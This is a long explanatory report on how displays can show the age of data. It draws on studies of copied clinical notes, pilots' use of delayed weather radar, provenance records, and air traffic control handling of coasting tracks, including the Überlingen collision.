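To find out how often copying causes errors, someone has to check the copied text against what happened. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, which studied an intensive care unit where the copied share of trainee doctors' notes had risen from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied parts of 173 notes with drug records, laboratory results, scans and signed orders, and found 521 errors, with at least one in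 149 of the notes (86%).

Only 58 of the errors were classed as "temporal", meaning that a copied statement described a situation that had since changed. In one, text copied from an earlier day's note still said that a patient's oxygen reading had "improved today" and that the doctors were stopping a heart drug, but the reading had since fallen and they had restarted the drug.

The true number of stale statements was probably higher than 58, because the reviewer put at least one in a different category, for notes that contradict the record. That doctor's note contained the words "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the past 24 hours. Of the three categories, only temporal errors became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). These errors were less common in notes with more template text, which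 fits the idea that a link to current data goes out of date less often than a copy. However, a single reviewer judged all the notes, and the study did not test cause and effect.

Steinkamp and colleagues argue against a simple ban on copying text between notes, because doctors copy partly to keep important facts where the next reader will find them. Without copies, those facts would be scattered across hundreds of notes. Designers can instead keep the original date and author attached to the pasted text. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends that programs that read notes give heavily duplicated ones less weight or decline to draw a conclusion from them.

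### The chance that data are stale

Once the true age is known, the operator needs to know how likely the data are to have changed since. A simple model gives

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−a / m)

where a is the data age and m is the average time between changes. To see where this comes from, divide the age into n short slices. If changes arrive at a constant rate, each slice has a chance of a/(nm) of containing one. The chance that every slice passes without a change is (1 − a/(nm))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−a/m) as the slices get shorter.

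For a medication list that changes every 60 days on average, a 30-day-old copy is stale with probability 1 − exp(−30/60), or 0.39.

| Age of list | Chance that it is stale |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 |
| 7 days | 0.11 |
| 30 days | 0.39 |
| 60 days | 0.63 |
| 90 days | 0.78 |

The designer can also solve the formula for age to set a rule for when to check. The age at which the risk reaches a chosen level p is −m × ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. If doctors check the pharmacy record only when such a list is over 30 days old, they accept a risk of up to 39% on the lists they don't check. To keep the risk below 10%, they would have to check every list older than about six days.

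The average time between changes has to come from records of real changes. In Anderson and colleagues' study of discharge prescriptions, 33% had changed within 90 days. That implies an average of about 225 days between changes for one prescription, or 45 days for a list of five.

The model assumes that a list is equally likely to change on any day, but real lists change in bursts, around appointments and hospital stays. Patients also differ, so an average over a whole clinic will be too long for some and too short for others. A designer with enough records should estimate separate averages for different groups of patients.

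With several inputs that change independently, the chance that at least one is stale is

1 − exp(−(a₁/m₁ + a₂/m₂ + … + aₙ/mₙ))

In this invented example, a dose depends on a patient's weight, a kidney test and a drug list. The weight is 90 days old and changes materially every 900 days, the kidney test is 2 days old and changes every 4 days, and the drug list is 30 days old and changes every 60 days. Dividing each input's age by the time between changes gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the chance that at least one input is stale is 67%. The weight sets the date of the conclusion because it is the oldest input, but it is the one least worth checking again. The kidney test is as likely to be stale as the drug list, even though it is 28 days newer.

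The formula suits data that stay correct until a distinct event makes them wrong. A storm moves constantly, so every radar picture of it is slightly out of date. It is more useful to estimate how far the storm has moved by multiplying its speed by the picture's age.

### Storing a provenance record

A system can date a conclusion by its oldest input, or a pasted paragraph by its original, only if it stores how each piece of data came about. The W3C's PROV standard describes this history in terms of entities, activities and agents, which *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file, a chart or one version of a document. An activity happened over time and used or produced entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It need not be an AI agent.

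Named links in a provenance record connect data to the steps and people that produced it. In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the links from the chart to the step that drew it, then to the figures grouped by region, and then to the government dataset and list of regions behind those figures. She also finds that a man named Derek grouped the figures and drew the chart on behalf of a chart company, so she knows whom to ask and which steps to check.

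The clinic's drug list would look like this:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Time | Agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, version 1 | Interview with the patient | 1 March | Nurse | – |
| List, version 2 | Spelling correction | 30 March | Clerk | Version 1 |
| Drug order | Emergency admission | 1 April | Doctor | Version 2 |

PROV treats every revision as a new entity, so the clerk's edit gets its own date without erasing the earlier one. A program can start at the drug order and follow the last column back to the interview on 1 March. If an entity has several sources, the program follows each of them and takes the oldest observation. The designer has to mark which activities were observations, because the program can't otherwise distinguish an interview from a spelling correction.

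Hospitals already store part of this history. The record system in the study by Grattan and colleagues classifies every character of a note by how it was entered, so the reviewer could highlight the copied text and hide the rest. The system could use the same data to mark copied text for the doctor reading the note.

A provenance record contains only the links that people or software create. Nobody linked the cardiologist's note of 10 March to the clinic's list, so someone tracing the drug order back would correctly find that the list was 31 days old but would see no sign that the cardiologist had stopped one of the drugs. Similarly, an analyst's note on the Minab site was not linked to the data it concerned.

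## Choosing how to show age: times, colours or a corrected picture

A designer who knows the age of the data must still choose how to show it. The screen can print the age, or print the time of the observation and let the operator work out the age. It can fade old data. It can also move old data to their expected current positions, so the operator doesn't have to think about their age.

Most of the experiments on this choice concern pilots and weather radar. They favour a printed age in minutes for quick reading. But pilots must then work out how far the storm has moved, which is harder than reading the age, and they do it poorly even without a deadline.

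### Printing an age or a time

*Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment* (Hua, 2014) compared three ways to mark the age of a radar picture. The "direct age" format gave the minutes since the observation, such as "-3mins". The "UTC" format gave the time of the observation and the current time in Coordinated Universal Time, the standard in aviation. The "clock" format drew both times on a clock face and coloured the wedge between the two minute hands red, so a bigger wedge meant an older picture.

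Twenty-one university students saw two radar pictures in the same format side by side for 10 seconds and clicked on the more recent one. Each student judged 45 pairs in each format, 15 in each of three ranges of picture age.

| Format | Correct, 1–9 min old | Correct, 10–19 min old | Correct, 20–29 min old | Correct overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct age | 96% | 94% | 90% | 93% | 2.0 s |
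| Clock | 84% | 81% | 59% | 75% | 2.6 s |
| UTC | 79% | 69% | 75% | 74% | 3.4 s |

(Hua's table prints 9.48% for direct age with the oldest pictures, evidently a slip for 90.48%, which fits the overall average.)

Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the clock face was nearly useless for pictures more than 20 minutes old. Hua's explanation is that people can compare two thin wedges but can't tell two large ones apart. The UTC format was slow because the students had to subtract one time from another. Even with 10 seconds to look, they got about one pair in four wrong.

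The task suited the direct age, since picking the newer of two pictures only required comparing two numbers. Operators often need to know instead whether the data predates a particular event. If a patient mentions that she saw her cardiologist on 10 March, a doctor whose screen reads "Last checked 1 March" knows at once that the list is older than the visit, but one whose screen reads "31 days old" has to count back. An age also has to be updated continually. On a printout, in a pasted note or on a frozen screen, "3 minutes old" is soon false, while the time of the observation stays true. Where there is room, a designer can show both, with the age in larger type.

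Pilots may not use the age of data even when they can read it. Hua describes simulator studies from 2001 and 2002 in which pilots knew at the start of the flight that their radar picture was 7 to 14 minutes old, but soon began to treat it as live. Some forgot the delay, and others chose to ignore it because of their workload. Two said they considered a picture of that age live, because the charts they studied before a flight could be hours old. In one of the studies, half the pilots did not use the age in their decisions, although on average they agreed that it was fairly apparent. Those screens printed the time in hours and minutes, so the pilots would have had to subtract to get the age. A better format might have led some of them to use it, but probably not the two who already knew the age and considered it good enough.

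### Working out where the storm is now

Hua's second experiment tested what pilots do once they know how old a radar picture is. Thirty-one pilots and student pilots saw pictures marked directly with their age, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes. A cross marked one point on a storm, and the pilots clicked where that point should be now. They then estimated how far it was from the aircraft and how far it would be 15 minutes later. Each pilot worked through 54 scenes with slow, medium and fast storms. Half the scenes played a loop of ten past pictures, and the other half showed a still picture with arrows for speed and direction.

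Someone who ignored the age would have clicked on the cross and missed by the distance the storm had moved. That distance is a baseline for judging the pilots' corrections.

| Scenes | Distance the storm had moved (nautical miles) | Pilots' average error in placing it (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 5 min old | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Picture 10 min old | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Picture 20 min old | 17.8 | 11.2 |
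| Slow storm | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Medium storm | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Fast storm | 19.0 | 11.2 |

With pictures 10 or 20 minutes old, the pilots' mental correction removed about a third of the error. With pictures 5 minutes old it removed almost none, and with slow storms the pilots would have done slightly better to leave the storm where the picture showed it. They moved slow storms too far (10.2 nautical miles on average instead of 5.8) and fast storms not far enough (14.5 instead of 19.0), as if every storm moved at an average speed. The error with fast storms is more dangerous, because a pilot can believe that a storm has not yet reached a place it already covers.

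The true distances in the table may be too large. A storm would have to move at about 86 knots to cover 7.1 nautical miles in 5 minutes, and Hua had planned for movements of only 2 to 5 nautical miles in those scenes. A mistake of scale would affect both columns equally, so the comparison between them would still hold.

When Hua asked the pilots how sure they were of the current distance to the storm, they averaged about 80%, whether the picture was 5 or 20 minutes old. So the label showed them the picture's age but didn't make them any less sure of conclusions that depended on it.

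The estimates also took time. Pilots needed about 18 seconds in total to answer the two distance questions with a loop and 20 seconds with a still picture, on top of the time to place the storm. *Effects of delayed weather radar images on pilots' spatial awareness* (Hua, Ling and Thomas, 2022), a journal article on the same experiment, concludes that pilots can process radar information that is 20 minutes old, with good awareness of fast storms "if pilots had no time limits", but a pilot close to a storm has limited time.

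Twenty-nine of the 31 pilots preferred the loop, but overall their estimates were no more accurate with it than with a still picture that had arrows. Knecht and Frazier (2015) warn in *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation Radar on General Aviation Pilots' Flight* that pilots may use loops to try to pick their way between storm cells, with fatal results.

### Fading old data

A colour scale adds no text to the screen, and an operator can read it while looking at the data. Bisantz, Stone and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Representations of Meta-Information*, tested colour for showing the age, uncertainty and source quality of information on a map. They laid coloured regions over different backgrounds and varied how vivid, bright or transparent the regions were. Participants ranked and rated the regions by the level of meta-information each one showed, and could put the levels in a suitable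 order with all three kinds of scale.

The difficulty was deciding which end of the scale should mean "more". Bisantz and colleagues found that the natural direction depended on which information mattered to the task and on how the region contrasted with the map behind it. *Assessment of Display Attributes for Displaying Metainformation on Maps* (Bisantz, Pfautz and colleagues, 2006), an earlier conference paper from the group, also found that the direction changed with the task and the wording of the question, but that the background had only limited effects.

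The task may have this effect because people expect whatever they are looking for to stand out. A commander choosing a target wants fresh reports, so he would probably read a vivid region as fresh. An assistant deciding which reports to check again is looking for old ones, and might read the same region as old.

The background can matter because a transparent region takes on some of the colour behind it. On a white map, a dark blue patch gets paler as it becomes more transparent, so the most solid patch is the darkest. On a black map, a light blue patch gets darker instead, so the most solid patch is the lightest. People who take "darker" to mean "more" will read the two maps in opposite directions. *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (2020) notes that earlier studies seemed to disagree about the effect of the background, and that a scale is easier to interpret when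 it matches what people expect the colours to mean. Many screens switch to a dark background at night, so a designer should test the scale on both backgrounds.

Colour is also poor at conveying amounts. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* compared how well people read visual features such as tilt, area and colour, and found that brightness and saturation (vividness) were both weak for estimating values. Differences in brightness also easily disrupted judgements of saturation. An operator could use fading to find the oldest item on a screen, but not to tell 10 minutes from 15. *Perception of Meta-Information Representation*, which measured how people perceive saturation and opacity, reports that designers often choose such scales without evidence about how people will read them.

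On a weather radar picture, green, yellow and red already stand for light, medium and heavy rain, so a pilot could mistake red faded to show age for lighter rain. Fading also makes old data harder to see, which is a problem when the data shows a thunderstorm that is still there.

Busy people may miss a mark even when it is made more prominent. *An Assessment of Time-Based Active Reminders on Weather Related Behavior* (Ahlstrom and Racine, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which stronger contrast between weather symbols and the map improved pilots' detection of changes by only about 12%. The paper also describes an experiment with a bracelet that vibrated whenever a weather symbol changed. Pilots who wore it were more aware of the weather but did not keep a safer distance from it, possibly because they still had to look at the screen to find out what had changed.

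### Cards that wear out

A display can also show age by changing the look or position of the object that holds the data. *Techniques for Managing Stale Mission Information through Card-Based Interfaces* (von Kelsch, Kane and Muller, 2017) describes a screen for military planners that puts each group of mission data, such as radar settings, on a digital card. Old cards look worn, as paper cards would. They can also have thicker or rougher borders, change background colour, or move to a different part of the screen. An icon in the card's title marks a card with several out-of-date items, and highlighting marks individual out-of-date values.

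The cards can also carry expiry dates, which, like a rule for when to check, already account for how fast the data change. Under the six-day limit from the previous section, the drug list last checked on 1 March would be marked "Check again after 7 March", and the doctor would only have to compare that date with today's. However, an expiry date can make data seem guaranteed until it passes, even though a cardiologist may stop a drug on 2 March.

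von Kelsch and colleagues report only preliminary, informal evaluations, so it is an open question whether worn cards make planners update their data sooner. Wear at least suits the task. A planner with hours to prepare can browse for worn cards, whereas someone with seconds to act needs the expiry date.

### Moving the picture to the present

Pilots are poor at projecting a storm's movement in their heads, so the display could do it for them. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) developed a system to do this, called NEXRAD Valid Now. *Nulled NEXRAD Radar Latency Research* (Dumont, Kessinger and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

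It begins by shortening the delay. Most systems wait for a radar's full set of sweeps, which takes five to six minutes, before they process any of it. NCAR's system makes a new picture every minute from whatever scans arrived in the past six minutes. Next, it divides the picture into boxes and searches for the shift that best lines up the rain in each box with the rain in an earlier picture. The shift, divided by the time between the pictures, gives the speed and direction of the storm at that point. The system then moves the rain along those directions, one minute at a time, up to 15 minutes ahead. For each part of the storm,

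present position = observed position + velocity × data age

A storm that moves at 30 knots and was last observed 12 minutes ago appears 6 nautical miles further along. If the speed is off by δv and the age by δa, the storm will be in the wrong place by about

a × δv + v × δa

where a is the data age and v the speed. In this example, an estimate that is 5 knots too slow leaves the storm 1 nautical mile short, and an age that is 2 minutes too low leaves it short by another. The correction therefore needs the true age as much as a printed label does. Had it used the age on the pilot's screen in the Bryan accident, it would probably have left the storm more than five nautical miles behind its true position.

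Dumont and colleagues put the typical error at about 1.5 kilometres over 15 minutes. Ahlstrom and Racine put it at about 1.5 miles from the edge of the storm, which is at least 60% more. Both figures are far smaller than the errors of 7 to 11 nautical miles that Hua's pilots made, although the storms and measurement methods differed.

Moving a storm's image on the display does not account for changes in the storm itself. NCAR tried adding growth and decay to the forecast, but this did not improve it. A cell that forms after the last scan will be missing from the corrected picture, just as it is from the old one. The corrected picture will also still show a gap between two cells after it has closed, unless the cells' movement closed it.

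#### What pilots made of it

There is little evidence on whether the corrected picture helps pilots. NCAR and the FAA gave 30 people of varying flying experience a remote test with 27 scenes, in which the radar picture had no delay (standing for the corrected picture) or was 7 or 11 minutes old. The participants judged their distance from a storm that was 16, 20 or 24 nautical miles away. Delay had no consistent effect on how quickly or confidently they answered, and they were as likely to overestimate the distance as to underestimate it. The main positive result was that estimates varied less when the picture had no delay. This is a benefit because the pilots who misjudge the distance most are the ones in danger, but the researchers called some of the conclusions disappointing.

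Ahlstrom and Racine report the FAA's own assessment, in which 50 pilots read a briefing, looked at examples and answered a survey. The pilots never flew with the corrected picture, so the assessment provides no evidence about how the picture affects their routes or their distance from storms.

In the survey, 31 of the 50 pilots (62%) answered that they perceived "no delay" in the picture, which the researchers marked as correct. Twenty-eight (56%) correctly said that the picture had a small degree of error. Only 21 (42%) picked the right description of how it differed from an ordinary radar picture, even though the pilots had just been briefed on the difference.

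Marking "no delay" as correct is questionable, because the picture represents the present moment but the radar observations behind it may be 15 minutes old. The 15 pilots who answered "small degree of delay" may have understood this better than some of those marked correct. A pilot who believes none of the data is old has no reason to wonder what has formed since the last scan.

When a forecast looks like an observation, people may also rely on it for decisions it can't support. The pilots thought the corrected picture would be useful, and almost all could accept an error of 1.5 miles, but they worried that others would use it to fly closer to storms or through gaps between them. A designer can reduce this risk by making the projection look different from an observation. The screen could draw the last observed storm with a solid outline and the projected storm with a dashed one, add a margin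 that widens as the data ages, and print "projected from 21:37 scan". No experiment described here tested this design, and the extra outlines would require some of the reading that the correction was meant to remove.

#### A countdown instead of a distance

The pilots in the FAA study also flew a simulator with a different aid. A small clock beside the aircraft symbol counted down the time until the plane would come within 20 miles of a storm, the minimum distance the FAA recommends for severe storms. The countdown began 10 miles before that boundary for one group and 20 miles before it for the other.

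The researchers expected this to help because pilots often think in minutes when they plan a flight. But the longer warning made no important difference. Both groups flew equally close to the storm, at an average distance of probably between 9.9 and 17.2 miles. Part of the reason is that the route ran between mountains towards Skagway in Alaska, so anyone who kept going could not stay 20 miles away. In an earlier study on the same route, the screen drew a line from the aircraft to the storm instead, and distances varied less from pilot to pilot. Ahlstrom and Racine suggest that pilots may steer by distance alone, or that the symbols on this display confused them. Either way, designers can't assume that converting data into a more convenient unit will improve decisions.

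Training may help more than either display. The FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* describe an experiment on pilots' use of radar pictures to manoeuvre around nearby storms. Training cut the share of pilots who did this from 100% to 44%, and raised pilots' average distance from the thunderstorm from 10.2 to 31.3 miles. The experiment had few pilots and the trained pilots' distances varied widely, but the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. It would probably be sensible to provide this kind of training with any picture that looks live.

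### How detail affects trust in old data

A picture's sharpness can affect how far people trust it, even though sharpness has nothing to do with age. Beringer and Ball (2004), in *The Effects of NEXRAD Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing*, divided 32 pilots into four equal groups for a simulated flight to Albuquerque, New Mexico, as heavy rain moved in. Three groups had radar pictures made of squares 2, 4 or 8 kilometres wide, and the fourth had no radar. The radar data were 6 minutes old when they appeared and were updated every 6 minutes. All the pilots could also see the weather through the window.

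| Display | Diverted to another airport | Came within 10 nautical miles of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km squares | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 km squares | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 8 km squares | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| No radar | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Pilots with the sharpest picture spent the most time looking at it, and took longer to decide whether to continue than those with 4-kilometre squares. Some delayed deciding, hoping the weather would clear enough to land. Half the pilots with 2- or 4-kilometre squares used the picture to manoeuvre around the storm, but nobody with 8-kilometre squares did. After the flight, the pilots looked at a series of radar slides and said when they would turn away. Those who had flown with radar generally waited longer when the slides were sharper.

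With only eight pilots in each group, the differences in average distance from the storm could be due to chance. The coarse pictures also contained more red, because each large square took the colour of the heaviest rain inside it. The pilots with 8-kilometre squares may therefore have turned away because the storm looked bigger, rather than because the picture lacked detail.

Still, the sharp picture showed more detail than data of that age could support. In 12 minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots travels 6 nautical miles (about 11 kilometres), which is more than five of the smallest squares. A gap two squares wide could therefore have moved away completely by the time a pilot reaches the position shown on the screen. A designer could enlarge the squares as the picture ages, so that each is at least as wide as the distance the storm may have moved. This would hide gaps that are too old to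 rely on, but it would also hide some safe routes, and pilots who kept finding clear air under red squares would learn to discount those squares.

### Comparing the forms

None of these studies tested a printed age, a colour scale and a corrected picture on the same task, so the ratings of reading effort below are partly judgement. A screen can combine these forms, such as by showing a projected storm with the time of the last scan printed beside it.

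| Form | Effort to read | What it conveys | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, such as "12 min old" | Low | How old the data are | Becomes false on a printout or frozen screen; the operator still has to work out what has changed |
| Time of observation | Medium | Whether the data came before or after a known event | Hurried readers subtract wrongly or don't try |
| Clock face with a coloured wedge | Medium | A rough age | Large wedges look alike |
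| Fading or another colour scale | Low | Which items are older than others | Readers may take the scale backwards or mistake it for something else, such as lighter rain |
| Worn card | Low | Which items need attention | Gives no exact age; has had only informal testing |
| Expiry date | Low | When to check again | Data can change before the date |
| Loop, or still picture with arrows | High | Speed and direction of movement | People misjudge how far the storm has moved since the last scan |
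| Coarser picture | Low | The general area of the hazard | Hides safe routes and can exaggerate the hazard |
| Picture projected to the present | Low | Where things probably are now | Leaves out anything new; people take a forecast for an observation |

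## Marking and removing old data on air traffic control screens

Air traffic controllers seldom have to work out how old a position is. When radar loses an aircraft, the software keeps its symbol moving along the expected path, changes the symbol to show that the position is predicted, and removes it if contact does not return within a set time. Pilots' weather displays have been tested with a similar projection, but without this combination of a warning mark and a time limit. Official documents describe the rules in detail, but no experiment described here tested whether they improve controllers' decisions.

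### What happens when a radar return is missing

A radar detects an aircraft about once per antenna turn, and each detection is called a plot. Software joins the plots that seem to come from the same aircraft into a track, which the controller sees as a moving symbol. Where several radars cover an area, the software averages their tracks. *Plots, Tracks and Labels* points out that even a normal symbol therefore shows a calculated position rather than the aircraft's exact position.

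New aircraft positions should arrive on a fixed schedule. Alford's *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance* summarises the requirements of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Where controllers keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, the interval used to check for updates can be at most 8 seconds, and 6 seconds is recommended. These figures could change, since EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* invited comments on a new edition until 26 August 2026.

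If a plot fails to arrive, a typical system goes through three steps:

1. It predicts the aircraft's position from the last available data and keeps the symbol moving. Controllers call this coasting.
2. It changes the symbol, sometimes more than once, to show that the track is coasting.
3. It drops the track if the plots do not resume.

According to *Lost Track Tool*, coasting normally lasts for three missed plots in a row, or 15 to 30 seconds. The screen then shows at least the aircraft's call sign and the coordinates where radar last observed it. Some systems add the time of the loss and the last observed altitude.

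UK rules in the CAA's *Surveillance data requirements* require the systems that feed these screens to report whether each position is coasted (predicted rather than detected) and what time it applies to. Both are necessary because a predicted position can apply to the present moment even though no radar has detected the aircraft for 20 seconds, so the time alone could make it look fresh. However, under the specification that Alford summarises, a system must supply the coasting status but need not display it.

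### When to drop a track

Muehe (1978) describes a tracker by how many successive detections it needs to start a track and how many successive misses it allows before dropping one. If it allows too few misses, aircraft that are still there keep vanishing from the screen. If it allows too many, the controller sees predictions that may be badly wrong.

A simple calculation shows how quickly both risks change. Suppose a radar detects an aircraft with probability P on each turn, independently of the other turns. A needless drop occurs when m misses follow a detection, so the expected number in N turns is about

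N × P × (1 − P)ᵐ

A radar antenna that rotates once every 8 seconds makes 450 rotations an hour. The table uses a detection probability of 90%, chosen for illustration. Its last column assumes that an airliner flying at 460 knots began turning at a 25-degree bank just after the last detection, while the software kept moving its symbol straight ahead.

| Misses before the drop | Time since last detection | Needless drops per aircraft per hour | Error in position if the aircraft turned |
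|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 s | 41 | 0.1 nautical miles |
| 2 | 16 s | 4 | 0.3 nautical miles |
| 3 | 24 s | 0.4 | 0.7 nautical miles |
| 5 | 40 s | 0.004 | 1.9 nautical miles |

Three misses looks like a reasonable compromise. Waiting for five would almost eliminate needless drops, but the symbol's position could then be off by more than a third of the 5-mile separation. In practice, misses also tend to come in runs, because a mountain or the aircraft's own banked wing can block the signal for several antenna rotations. A banked wing is a particular problem because the aircraft is usually turning, which is when the predicted position is least accurate.

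Dropping an aircraft's track from the screen is safe only if the controller notices. EUROCONTROL's *Impact on ATC from a loss of aircraft transponder function* (2019) examines what happens when an aircraft's transponder, which answers the radar with its identity and altitude, stops working in flight. According to the study, a controller who notices the loss would have slightly more work, but would still have radio contact and could separate the aircraft by other procedures. The study treats an unnoticed loss as the critical case.

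The study's priority is therefore that controllers see the notice of a loss without delay. One method it describes is to freeze the last position on the screen until the controller confirms seeing the notice. This keeps a symbol from disappearing while the controller is looking elsewhere, but the frozen symbol must look very different from a live one, or it becomes the kind of old data the drop rule was meant to remove.

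### What controllers do with extra information

Riveiro, Helldin and Falkman (2014), in *Influence of meta-information on decision-making*, draw lessons from four evaluations of displays that show how good a system's information is. One display, for air defence, showed the quality of each track and the uncertainty in sensor readings such as position, speed and altitude. Another showed drivers how certain it was that the car could drive itself. In the third evaluation, air traffic operators identified aircraft using a support system that attached qualifiers to its proposals. The fourth display gave fighter pilots information at different levels of detail for classifying targets.

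The four evaluations examined confidence, trust, workload, time and performance. Measuring these separately is useful because a mark could make controllers more confident without improving their decisions. None of the evaluations was about the age of data. The air defence study comes closest, because a track's quality normally falls as it coasts, but the study combines age with other sources of error.

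DST Group, an Australian defence research body, reviewed studies of transparency in autonomous systems (how much a system shows about its own workings). Some transparency seemed to improve operators' performance, but too much could reduce it. The findings did not establish how much or what kind to show.

Trapsilawati and Chen, in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness*, found a similar pattern with controllers in Singapore. Thirty civil and military controllers handled simulated traffic of 60 aircraft. One group had the ordinary screen, another also had a display of an aircraft's planned altitude along its route, and the third had altitude, speed, rate of climb and position on the map. Controllers rated their own workload from 0 to 100 and answered questions about the traffic as they worked.

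| Added display | Average workload | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 59% |
| Altitude only | 61.9 | 72% |
| Altitude, speed, climb and position | 67.4 | 57% |

The altitude display reduced workload compared with the ordinary screen (p = 0.02). It may also have improved awareness, but with about ten controllers per group, that difference could be chance (p = 0.06). The fuller display made no significant difference to workload or awareness. Trapsilawati and Chen suggest it overloaded people. If they are right, changing a symbol the controller already watches is a better way to mark old data than adding a panel of ages. However, the experiment tested the amount of information, not its age.

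A label naming the source of advice could also change how readily a controller accepts it, even if the quality of the advice stays the same. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying*, a paper on the acceptance of automation, reviews evidence that people initially trust automated advisers more than human ones, but trust them less when they perform badly. It also cites Madhavan and Wiegmann's conclusion that operators judge advice partly by whether it seems to come from a person or a machine, and from a novice or an expert.

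None of these experiments gave controllers the same traffic with and without marks on old positions, or tested whether explaining a piece of advice helps controllers notice that the advice depends on an old position. Trapsilawati and Chen's simulation would suit such a test. Researchers could interrupt the radar returns from a few aircraft and record how soon controllers noticed, and whether they then kept other traffic further from those aircraft.

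### The Überlingen collision

Controllers also need to know whether their traffic-monitoring software is working. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet, both under the control of the Zurich centre, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes how the controller lost a warning without knowing it.

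Zurich's system had a visual alert that marked a pair of aircraft two minutes before they were due to come too close. Technicians changing the system that night had the workstations switched to a backup mode at 21:13, and by 21:18 the visual alert was unavailable. One controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, as was usual at night. He was also trying to phone an airport about a late arrival, but the phones were not working properly.

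| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21:33:00 | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich |
| 21:33:24 | An alert appears in Karlsruhe, where controllers then try eleven times to phone Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment for a normal descent order that would keep the required separation |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller begins to order the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Boeing's own collision warning system tells its crew to descend |
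| 21:35:00 | An audible alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The visual alert would have given the controller about 50 seconds to act before the last safe moment. He ordered the Tupolev to descend a minute after that moment. The Tupolev's warning system told its crew to climb, but they kept following his order, and both aircraft descended.

BFU identified the immediate causes of the collision as the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's descent against their own warning system's instruction. It listed management's tolerance of leaving one controller on duty at night among the deeper causes. It did not blame the collision on the missing alert. It considered the backup mode good enough for safe operation and held that controllers must be able to work without the alert.

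#### Knowing the mode but not what it lacked

The controller knew he was in backup mode and remembered that it required him to keep aircraft 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5. But according to the BFU's analysis, he was not aware that the visual alert was gone, although its summary states that he remembered this only later. Neither controller had read the written notice about the night's work, which mentioned the backup mode without explicitly stating that it lacked the alert. The system gave no automatic notice that the alert was unavailable.

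The workstation marked unavailable modes in red, but controllers had to know what a mode included to understand what they had lost. Most of the Zurich controllers whom investigators interviewed were not fully familiar with what they lost in backup mode. They could have understood a message such as "Visual conflict alert off" without that knowledge.

Such a message might not have prevented the collision, because the controller would still have had to find the conflict himself. But the BFU thought that a controller who knows the alert is missing may plan more cautiously. The second controller left at about 21:15, after the switch to backup mode, so if the message had appeared at the moment of the switch, both controllers might have seen it and had a reason to stay together.

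#### Positions that were seconds old

Old data played a small part as well. Zurich's screens updated every 12 seconds, and the Boeing eventually descended at 2,600 feet a minute, or 520 feet between updates. The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it was already 400 feet lower. BFU gives the earliest time he could have seen the descent as 21:35:12 in one passage and 21:35:24 in another, because the earlier update showed a drop of only 100 feet, which was within normal tolerances. The later time was eight seconds before the collision, too late for a "12 s old" label beside the altitude to be of use. Only faster updates or a direct report from the aircraft could have helped. The Boeing's crew did report their descent by radio at 21:35:19, but the controller did not hear it.

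When the controller looked back at the screen after the collision, the Tupolev appeared as a red point, which meant that radar no longer received its signal. The Boeing's symbol had disappeared. He called the Tupolev three times and never called the Boeing. This may be because he had been giving instructions to the Tupolev, but his failure to call the Boeing also fits EUROCONTROL's concern that a controller can overlook an aircraft whose symbol vanishes.

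### Showing whether the aid is working

An operator who sees no alert usually takes that as a sign that all is well. How much it should reassure depends on whether the alert is on. If a conflict has probability p, a working alert catches a share s of conflicts, and there are no false alarms, the chance of a conflict when the screen shows no alert is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is heading for a conflict and the alert detects 95% of such pairs. When the alert is on, a pair it hasn't flagged has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of heading for a conflict. When the alert is off, the chance is 1 in 1,000, or 20 times higher, but the screen looks the same. The screen should therefore show whether the alert is on, along with the age of its data.

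The message should appear where the operator would expect the alert, and should identify the missing function and what to do about it, for example "Visual conflict alert off since 21:18: keep 7 miles apart". It should stay there until the function returns. The audible alert at Zurich played "conflict, conflict" once and required no acknowledgement, so anyone who missed it would not hear it again.

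Which part of the system detects the fault also matters. Zurich's main radar computer kept working in the background that night, but technicians had cut its connection to the controllers' screens, so a fault light on the computer itself could have stayed off. A safer arrangement is for the computer to send a short signal every few seconds, and for the workstation to display a warning when several in a row fail to arrive. The aid is then monitored like an aircraft track, with updates due on a schedule and a limit on how many can be missed.

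### Which parts would work for other records

Marking and removing old data works unusually well for aircraft. Radar should detect each one every few seconds, so a missing plot is informative. An airliner can't stop or reverse, which limits how wrong a short-term prediction of its position can be. All tracks age at roughly the same rate, so one rule for when to drop a track works for the whole screen. A controller who loses a track can usually ask the pilot where the aircraft is.

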